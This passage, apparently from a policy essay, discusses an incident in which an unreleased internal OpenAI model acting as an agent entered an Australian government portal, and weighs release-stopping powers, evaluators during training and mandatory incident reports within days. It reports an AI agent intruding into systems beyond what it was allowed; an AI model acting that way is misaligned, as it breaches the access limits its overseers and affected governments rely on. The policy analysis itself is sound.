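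None of these rights would have protected Australia, because the agent that entered its portal was an internal model that OpenAI had not released. To prevent such an intrusion, a power to stop releases would have to extend to training and testing, where Amodei wants to place his evaluators and where companies are most protective of their secrets. A right to prompt warning would be easier to grant. Kwon told the Australian committee that OpenAI had delayed its warning because it wanted more facts, and that it now thinks giving partial information early is better. The government is considering making reports of such incidents mandatory, and OpenAI says it would welcome that. Giving every country a right to such a report within, say, three days of a developer discovering an intrusion would not make any developer lose its lead or give any country a dangerous system.
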